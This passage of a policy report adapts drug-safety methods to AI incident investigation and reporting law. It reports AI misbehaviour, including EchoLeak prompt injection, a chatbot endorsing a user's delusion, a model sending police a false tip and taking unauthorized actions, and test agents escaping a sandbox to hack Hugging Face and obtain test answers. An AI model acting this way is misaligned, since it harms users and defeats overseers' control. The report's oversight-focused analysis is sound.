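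Suppose investigators take the man's conversation up to the point where he first mentioned traffic lights, and have the chatbot reply 1,000 times. It endorses his belief in 400 of the replies. When they switch off its memory of earlier conversations, the number falls to 100. Removing the instruction to act as a loyal friend instead reduces it only from 400 to 380. The memory feature therefore seems to be the main problem, and the developer knows what to fix.

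Removing one component at a time can also mislead. If the memory and the instruction were each enough to make the chatbot agree with him, removing either one would change nothing, and the investigators might wrongly conclude that neither mattered. They would see the effect only if they removed both. Components may also be harmful only when combined, as OpenAI suspected of the changes in its GPT-4o update.

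A failure to reproduce the reply is weak evidence that something is wrong with the log. Chatbots generate text partly at random, so a rare reply may not appear in 1,000 replays. Long conversations are harder to replay than single replies. If the chatbot had questioned the man's belief in May, he would have written something different next, so the rest of the log would no longer apply. Investigators could have another model play his part, but then the result would depend on how well that model imitated him.

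The main limit of replay is that it tests what the chatbot writes, not how its replies affected the person who was harmed. Endorsing the belief in 40% of replies is good evidence of what this version tends to write to someone in his position. It doesn't show whether he would have given up the belief that spring if the chatbot had disagreed with him, and investigators have no way to test that.

### The records an investigator needs

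Replay also requires records that incident databases don't collect. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out which ones. They focus on agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Their framework, which borrows from aviation safety, traces an incident to three kinds of factors:

- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the code that connects the model to its tools.
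- Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a malicious web page.
- Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent noticed, interpreted, decided or acted. The term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

The framework has been applied to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers found and Microsoft fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal private data. The contextual factor was the email, and the system factor was software that failed to filter it or block the leak. But the public record doesn't show whether the model mistook the instructions for the user's own or recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway. These two faults might need different fixes.

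To settle questions like this, Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have:

- activity logs, with every prompt, reply and action, any outside text the model read, and its written reasoning
- the exact version of the system, its settings, a list of recent changes and, in serious cases, access to the model itself
- details of each tool, including its version, what it allowed the agent to do and any errors

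Some of the records that help show whether an AI system caused a harm are private or commercially sensitive. Incident reports could include the version number and logs with the sensitive parts removed, while the developer keeps the full records in case investigators ask. The model's written reasoning needs to be read with some caution, because it doesn't always match how the model arrived at its answer.

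In the invented case, these records would show which version the man used, whether an update arrived in April and what information the chatbot had stored about him. An assessor would still need medical records and interviews to find out how he slept, what medicines he took and when his friends first noticed a change.

Developers may also delete the logs too soon. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept conversations for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Under a 30-day rule, the developer would have deleted the man's March conversations before he reached the hospital in June. The 13-year-old's log went back three months, and doctors learned what was in it because her parents found it on her phone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with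 financial decisions. There seems to be a case for keeping weeks-long emotional conversations for longer too, though they are among the records users would most want deleted.

### From single cases to a general link

Neither a collection of "possible" cases nor a high reporting ratio establishes that chatbots cause delusions. *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (Ohta, Ota and Ohta, 2026) counts disproportionality analysis as causality assessment only if someone also interprets the result causally, for example by considering what else could explain it.

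For that step, epidemiologists often use nine considerations that the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965, during the debate over smoking and lung cancer. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* quotes his warning that they were not "hard and fast rules of evidence". Only timing is essential, because a cause has to come before its effect. The table applies these considerations to chatbots and delusions.

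| Consideration | What it asks | Chatbots and delusions |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the harm much more common among users? | Unknown without a comparison with similar non-users |
| Consistency | Do different studies agree? | Danish and US record searches both found cases, but by similar methods |
| Specificity | Is the harm tied to this one cause? | No, delusions have many causes |
| Timing | Did use come first? | In some cases, while in others the symptoms did |
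| Dose | Does more use bring more harm? | Hard to tell, since illness can increase use |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Yes, chatbots often agree with false beliefs |
| Coherence | Does the link fit with other knowledge? | A large effect should raise rates of psychosis as use spreads, but a small one might not be visible |
| Experiment | Does changing the exposure change the harm? | Companies could test this |
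| Analogy | Does something similar cause similar harm? | People can come to share the delusions of someone close to them |

To argue that a causal link is plausible, Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research that found popular models validate users 50% more than people do, even in potentially harmful situations. Plausibility is weaker evidence than it might seem, because researchers can usually think of a mechanism once they suspect a link.

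Epidemiologists use Hill's considerations especially when a randomized trial would be unethical or impossible. *GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects*, for example, applies them to suspected psychiatric effects of a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, but describes such evaluations as interpretive.

An AI company could run an A/B test that randomly gives half of its users a version of its chatbot designed to challenge false beliefs, and compare signs of psychosis in the two groups. This may avoid the ethical problem of giving people a more sycophantic chatbot to see whether they become delusional. Psychosis is rare, so the test would need a very large number of users. The company would also have to follow users' health as well as their messages, because a chatbot that discouraged delusional talk might seem to prevent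 delusions when people had only stopped mentioning them.

### Misuse and discrimination

Assessors using these methods assume that a product may have harmed its user, but some AI harms don't fit that pattern. When someone deliberately misuses an AI system, the harm has an obvious human cause. The man on trial in Zürich, for example, had reportedly used ChatGPT to plan a knife attack. A Naranjo assessor would deduct a point because his wish to hurt someone is an alternative cause, but the total score would be of little use in judging the chatbot's role. That role depends on whether the chatbot's help made the attack more likely or more severe. His chat log might show whether he learned anything he couldn't easily have found elsewhere.

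With deepfakes, nobody doubts that an AI tool made the image, so a drug scale that runs from "doubtful" to "definite" adds little. Investigators want to know which tool it was and whether its safeguards failed. The framework from Ezell and colleagues suits misuse better because it covers faults such as dangerous material in the training data and calls for the records that would reveal them.

Discrimination can be impossible to see in a single case. If a bank's algorithm rejects a woman's loan application, the decision itself may not show that her sex played a part. The Naranjo scale wouldn't help, because she has no symptoms that could stop or return.

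Replay works much better here than with delusions, because the system's output is itself the harm. Investigators can change the applicant's recorded sex, leave everything else the same and run the application again. If the algorithm now approves the loan, her sex made the difference. If it still rejects the application, that doesn't clear the bank, because the algorithm may be penalizing something that often goes with being a woman, such as a period of part-time work.

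Finding that kind of discrimination requires group-level tests like the sequential test for complaints. Suppose the bank rejects 30% of its qualified female applicants and 20% of equally qualified men. Of every 30 qualified women it rejects, about 10 would have received a loan if the bank had treated them like the men. As with the rofecoxib patients, no one can tell from the figures which 10 they were, so the bank would have to review all 30 applications.

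## What AI incident databases would have to change

Drug-safety methods need little information about each case, but it must be the same information for every case. Editors based the AI incident databases on news stories, which vary widely in what they include.

### Four things every drug report needs

Drug-safety staff treat a report as valid if it has an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. A patient's age or sex is enough to make them identifiable, because staff only need to know that the patient exists. A message that someone died while taking a drug, with no other details, isn't valid, because death is an outcome and nobody has described a reaction. Companies keep incomplete reports and try to get the missing details. Under European guidance, they should do the same with press stories about their drugs.

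This test would remove many entries from AI incident counts. For example, half of the 2025 self-harm entries that Mengesha and colleagues found in the AI Incident Database (AIID) would have failed it because they had no patient.

The rule would need an exception for harms that fall on groups. Nobody could name the readers who stopped seeing independent Turkish news outlets when Google changed its search algorithms. A database could accept a group as the affected party if the reporter can describe who belongs to it.

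### Precise terms that add up to broad ones

MedDRA, the vocabulary that drug regulators use, has five levels. A coder picks the closest match from more than 80,000 lowest-level terms. The dictionary organizes those terms into successively broader groups, with 27 groups at the top level.

| MedDRA level | Example from MedDRA | Invented AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-level term | Feeling queasy | Scribe added drug use that the patient never mentioned |
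| Preferred term | Nausea | False drug history in a medical note |
| High-level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | False statement in a medical record |
| High-level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | False statement about a real person |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | Fabricated output |

Analysts usually count preferred terms and combine related ones when cases are scarce. Their choice of terms can leave gaps, as when the rofecoxib search left out plain "myocardial infarction". MedDRA includes ready-made lists of related terms that help analysts avoid such gaps.

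Precise terms would also make disputes about broad categories easier to settle. For example, Jiao and colleagues' main result depends on which broad category one disputed type of failure belongs to. If every incident had a precise code, anyone could regroup the cases without rereading them. Two people would still need to code a sample independently, because coders often disagree.

A MedDRA term can belong to more than one broad group, but it has one primary group so that analysts don't count it twice. An AI vocabulary would need the same rule for a sexual deepfake, which is both sexual content and impersonation.

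AI incident records also need two codes, whereas a drug report usually needs only one. One code would describe the system's behavior, for red teams to use, and the other would describe what happened to people. The behavior code could then refer to the test, if any, that covers that behavior.

### Recognizing the same case twice

A patient, her doctor and the manufacturer may each report the same reaction. The WHO's drug-safety center looks for such duplicates by scoring pairs of reports, using a method that Niklas Norén and colleagues published in 2005. In simplified form, each field adds

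score = log2(chance of this result in true duplicates / chance of this result in unrelated reports)

Suppose two reports name the same chatbot and the same town but give different ages for the user.

- A fifth of unrelated pairs name the same chatbot, compared with 95% of duplicates, so the match adds log2(0.95/0.2) = 2.2.
- Only 1 in 500 unrelated pairs name the same town, compared with 90% of duplicates, so that match adds log2(0.9/0.002) = 8.8.
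- The ages differ in 98% of unrelated pairs but only 5% of duplicates, which takes away 4.3.

The total is just under 7, which means this combination is about 100 times as common among duplicates as among unrelated pairs. But each new report has to be compared with every older one, so a few unrelated pairs will score this high by chance. A person should check the pair before merging the records.

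AI incident databases have a bigger duplicate problem than drug safety databases because one event can produce dozens of articles. AIID's editors group articles about the same event by hand, while the OECD's monitor uses software that still misses some duplicates.

Merging similar reports too readily is also risky. If a faulty update makes a chatbot give hundreds of people the same bad advice on the same day, their reports will look alike. Software that treated them as duplicates would hide the kind of cluster that analysts are looking for.

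### A minimum record for AI

An AIID incident page gives a date, a short description, the alleged developer and deployer, the people allegedly harmed or nearly harmed, and links to the articles. AIAAIC's entries add details such as the country, the sector, the type of technology and the system's purpose. These fields are good for finding cases but less useful for pharmacovigilance-style analysis, because neither database routinely records the software version, who first noticed the problem or how strong the evidence of causation is.

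The OECD's common reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria in eight groups, which cover the incident, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and technical matters such as the data and the model. Only seven of the criteria are mandatory, so two countries could both follow the framework and have few fields in common.

A short record that everyone completes would be more useful for detecting signals than a long one that most people leave half empty. The table shows a possible seven-field version, using the case of Rebecca Green, the Australian patient whose medical record reportedly came to include a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms.

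| Field | Her case, from the news coverage | Who could add more |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | AI medical scribe, version unknown | The clinic or the developer |
| Use | Transcribing a first appointment with a urologist | The clinic |
| Event | False drug history in a medical note | The clinic, by checking other notes for similar errors |
| Outcome | False entry in her record, effect on her care unknown | The patient and her later doctors |
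| Reporter | The patient, through the ABC | The patient |
| Evidence | A news report | The clinic, if it kept the recording |
| Causality grade | Possible | Anyone who can compare the recording with the note |

The grade is "possible" because the news coverage alone can't rule out other explanations, such as an error by someone editing the note. If the recording contained nothing about mushrooms and nobody had edited the note, the grade could rise to "probable".

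"Unknown" should be an acceptable answer in most fields, but a blank shouldn't, because analysts can't tell whether a blank means nobody knew or nobody asked. The system, the event, the reporter and the affected person would be compulsory, as in a drug report. The event field needs three dates: when the event happened, when someone noticed it and when that person reported it.

The Philadelphia police case shows why all three dates matter. An Anthropic model under test sent the police a false tip about a homicide in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew, so a stricter reporting deadline would have made little difference, though better monitoring might have helped.

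### Who should report, and to whom?

Improving the reporting form still leaves open the question of who fills it in. Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven choices that anyone setting up a reporting system has to make. The right-hand column applies these choices to the AIID.

| Choice | Options | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or accountability for harm | Learning |
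| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outside groups, companies, their employees, governments | Anyone, to a nonprofit's editors |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Open or anonymous |
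| What happens next | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Public disclosure |

Wei and Heim use "hazard" for a flaw in a system and "situation" for a flaw that has been exposed to the outside world. An AI scribe's tendency to invent drug histories is a hazard, and it becomes a situation when a clinic starts using the scribe. The OECD uses "hazard" more broadly, so databases would have to agree on one meaning before they could pool records.

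No group of reporters sees an entire AI incident. Members of the public know what happened to them and can often save a screenshot, but they rarely know the model version or whether other people had the same problem. They may also hide embarrassing facts, such as how long they believed a scammer's cloned voice.

Doctors, teachers and other professionals see many cases and have a better idea of what would have happened without the AI. A psychiatrist can tell whether a patient's delusions are unusual, and a clinic manager may notice that an AI scribe keeps making the same mistake. But professionals may not want to report an error they should have caught, especially if their employer hadn't approved the software.

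Developers have the logs, version history and usage figures, but they also have the most to lose from a candid report. They can't see what users do after closing the chat window, and if anyone can download a model, its developer may not see how people use it at all. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including companies that build products on someone else's model.

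The reporting of collisions between wildlife and aircraft shows the value of overlapping sources. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of these collisions reach the US aviation regulator. One central system supplies most of the reports, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff account for 7% of the reports and add details to another 7% that others had sent in.

Wei and Heim think independent AI databases lack this kind of support from industry and government. Most of the AIID's top contributors come from civil society. Eight of the nine industries had reporting systems besides independent databases.

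### What the law requires in December 2026

Developers of the largest models now have some legal duties to report incidents, or soon will. The rules cover few companies and mostly very serious events.

| Rule | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline | What authorities must publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A "serious incident" | Without undue delay | No individual reports |
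| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | A "serious incident" | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for disrupted critical infrastructure | No individual reports |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No individual reports; anonymized yearly summary to lawmakers and the governor |
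| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours, plus 24 hours to tell public safety agencies of an imminent danger | No individual reports; anonymized summary to lawmakers and the governor from January 2028 |
| US federal process | All AI companies | "Incidents involving their models" | Immediately | Not specified |

In the EU, a serious incident is one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition is much broader than the US state definitions, and Article 73 would apply it to many ordinary systems. But in July 2026 an amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2, 2028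 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 55 already applies, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days for reporting without "undue delay" under that article, depending on the type of incident.

California's law, which took effect in January 2026, recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. They appear in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025), from an online archive of AI laws:

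- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or modification, that results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

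SB 53's reporting form and the minimum drug report each have four fields. SB 53's are the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. New York's form has the same four, according to IRMI, an insurance publisher. Neither law requires a field for the software version or the affected person, so an analyst could count the reports but would struggle to compare them.

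Members of the public can also use the form. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. The office's first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

New York's regulator has more freedom to improve on this. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new state office can write rules that require further reporting, including of information gathered after an incident. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

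The office is still small and got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). It opened a registration portal for developers on November 10. A week later, the attorney general announced an enforcement team (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The state's public records law will not cover the incident reports (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*).

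The federal process began on October 9, 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unauthorized actions on government and other websites. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that companies must disclose such incidents immediately and that the process "is not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) note in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement mentioned no penalties or means of enforcement.

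The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and gave itself 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build the reporting system. The task force didn't discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If the federal government sets a standard at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with that standard instead.

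### What a high threshold leaves out

In July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment, and they had escaped and tried to get the answers to the test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, call it the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public.

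At a hearing on August 10, a California official said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena think the breach might meet parts of that definition but probably not the requirement to show a materially higher catastrophic risk. They also object that a developer would often need a full investigation to know whether this category required a report, even though the report might be what prompts the investigation.

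The state's emergency services office replied that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is a reasonable limit for a law about catastrophes. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that none of the agent escapes disclosed by the end of November clearly met the threshold in California or New York, or the similar one in Illinois, whose law also takes effect in 2027. California's first yearly summary may therefore contain very little, even though there were many such incidents in 2026.

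Drug regulators would have learned almost nothing from a threshold like this. The CDC acted on RotaShield after 15 reports, each about one child. The state laws would also miss most of the harms that incident databases record. A false medical record, a sexual deepfake or a delusion that a chatbot encouraged would nearly always fall outside all four categories.

OpenAI's incentives changed once the breach was public. It published a report, let outside researchers investigate, and then asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). However, the investigators agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. OpenAI also limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May, more than a month before that period began.

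California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the breach (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not volunteer, but it is a slow way to learn what to test next.

Fischer and Presta note that it also remains unclear whether the EU's broader definition required OpenAI to report the breach. Guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it isn't binding. OpenAI did report the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

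US guidance already sets a lower threshold. On October 16, three federal agencies published voluntary practices that define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. Hoefer explains that the definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. The guidance defines near misses separately. The Hugging Face breach appears to fit the definition of a control incident easily. The visa applications also appear to fit, because the model was supposed to fill in a practice form.

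Even that definition covers only one type of failure. It leaves out cases where an attacker tricks a model into misbehaving, or where a chatbot follows all its instructions and still harms a user. A regulator could handle these by giving each type of harm its own reporting threshold, with a short form for minor events and a longer one for serious events. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest that a law can reasonably cover more kinds of incident if the paperwork is lighter.

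### From a report to a new test

In drug safety, someone has to review each signal by a certain date. European regulators, for example, assign signals to a lead country, and a standing committee recommends what to do about them. The AI field has many of the people needed for this work but no procedure that connects them.

Suppose an AI incident database receives six reports in three months of AI scribes adding false drug histories. An analyst checks that the reports concern six different patients and publishes the cluster. Someone then has to ask the clinics for recordings and the developer for its version history. If the fault is real, the developer fixes it, and safety test writers decide whether to add it to the list of harms they test for. The AILuminate benchmark, for example, has no category for false statements in medical notes.

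At present, the analyst could do little more than publish the cluster and hope somebody responds. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, recommends independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses, and that developers submit plans for fixing failures and be checked on whether they carry them out. A proposed second version of New York's law would require audits by state-licensed firms, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety* (2026).

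Investigators would need much more than the four fields on the state forms. After the Hugging Face breach, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that the public record couldn't answer: how hard the test environment was to escape, what incentives the agents' instructions had created, how long detection took, and whether there had been earlier warnings. Each answer would suggest a different change to future tests. For example, testers should vary the instructions if they had pushed the agents toward cheating, or start by fixing the environment if it was weak.

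Test writers also need a reason to respond. A database could publish a quarterly list of behavior codes that have at least three independent reports but no matching test. Organizations such as MLCommons could reply to each code by adding a test, asking for more evidence or explaining why the behavior doesn't belong in a safety test. Students' use of chatbots to write essays might well get the last reply. A written refusal would be useful because it would show readers that someone had considered the harm.

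Reports also have to reach people who can act on them. Some state laws restrict what agencies may pass on, and Arnold and Llerena worry that important findings will stay in a state office with little authority. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests using a platform that financial regulators already share.

### Would the system drown in reports?

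Overload is a serious risk for any scheme open to the public. If 1 in 10,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users sent one report a week, the scheme would receive about 11,400 reports a day, well above the 6,500 a day that the FDA's drug database received in 2022. At five minutes per report, around 120 people would have to read for eight hours a day to keep up.

Software can assign provisional codes to reports, as MIT's already does for the AIID, so staff need to read in full only the reports of death or injury and a random sample of the rest. A random 5% would be 570 reports a day. Because the sample is random, analysts can estimate how many reports of each kind the other 95% contain, although they would still miss some rare problems. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on implementing SB 53, counts the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will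 shape California's approach for years.

False reports are harder to deal with for AI than for drugs, because a language model can write thousands of plausible ones. In the Philadelphia case, a model already sent a false report through a public form without anyone telling it to. Requiring a working contact address and a copy of the conversation would deter casual fakes. Developers could catch many of the rest by confirming whether a conversation with a given reference number took place. Analysts should keep unconfirmed reports but look for signals both with and without them.

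Protecting privacy makes some of these checks harder. Software finds duplicate reports by comparing details such as age and town, which could also identify someone. The usual compromise, as with the FDA's drug reports, is to publish the codes and let only approved staff read the full account. Outside researchers would then have less information.

Liability may be the biggest obstacle to honest reports from companies. A good report covers what failed and what engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer notes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly that information. AI rules could easily include the US medical device provision that a report isn't an admission of fault. GovAI goes further and proposes trying out safe harbors to protect companies that report early and candidly.

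Confidential reporting, as in aviation, is the strongest form of this protection. Aviation's scheme doesn't protect people who report accidents or crimes, and AI rules would need similar limits. Otherwise a company could avoid the consequences of a death by reporting it first. Near misses suit confidential reporting much better, since there is usually no victim who needs to know what happened.

Employees and outside testers also need protection. SB 53 protects some employees who raise concerns but doesn't protect testing firms from retaliation, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. These firms can be the first to see a failure. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and that Google told the public almost two months later, when a newspaper asked about it.

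The cost to companies depends mostly on how much they have to investigate, since the forms are short. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a full report once the company has dealt with the problem. Less urgent incidents could go into a periodic summary. The public cost would be larger because it would include paying reviewers and investigators. Without them, companies would still bear the cost of reporting, but people would learn little from the reports.

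### What a volunteer database can do now

A volunteer database can improve its records without anyone's permission. Adding the seven fields to the AIID's roughly 1,700 incidents would take about 425 hours, at 15 minutes per incident. A group of about 25 people, the size of the one that built AIAAIC's harm taxonomy, could finish in about 17 hours each. They would have to enter "unknown" in the version field for most of the old cases, but they could record better information for new cases from the start.

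Editors could also separate events that affected particular people from test results, statistics and general warnings. They could agree with AIAAIC and the OECD on shared behavior codes, write to the people in news stories for missing details, and publish clusters without claiming to know the cause. A form for one type of product, such as AI scribes, would be a manageable way to start collecting reports directly from patients and clinicians.

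Developers could help close some gaps without a new law. A developer could publish dated version histories and monthly usage figures for each product, which would let analysts match reports to versions and estimate rates. It could also give databases a named contact. Developers seem to need proper contacts too, since when an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health statistics site, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox.

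Only a government can make an unwilling company report, hand over logs or answer an investigator's questions. Legal protection for people who report also requires legislation or a regulator's promise not to use the reports against them.

The most urgent legal change may be a rule on how long developers must keep records. GovAI recommends specifying which data they must preserve. Some incidents take months to reach the AIID, and a developer that deletes conversations after 30 days will no longer have them when an editor asks. Until the rules change, a reporting form should begin by telling people to save a copy of the conversation.
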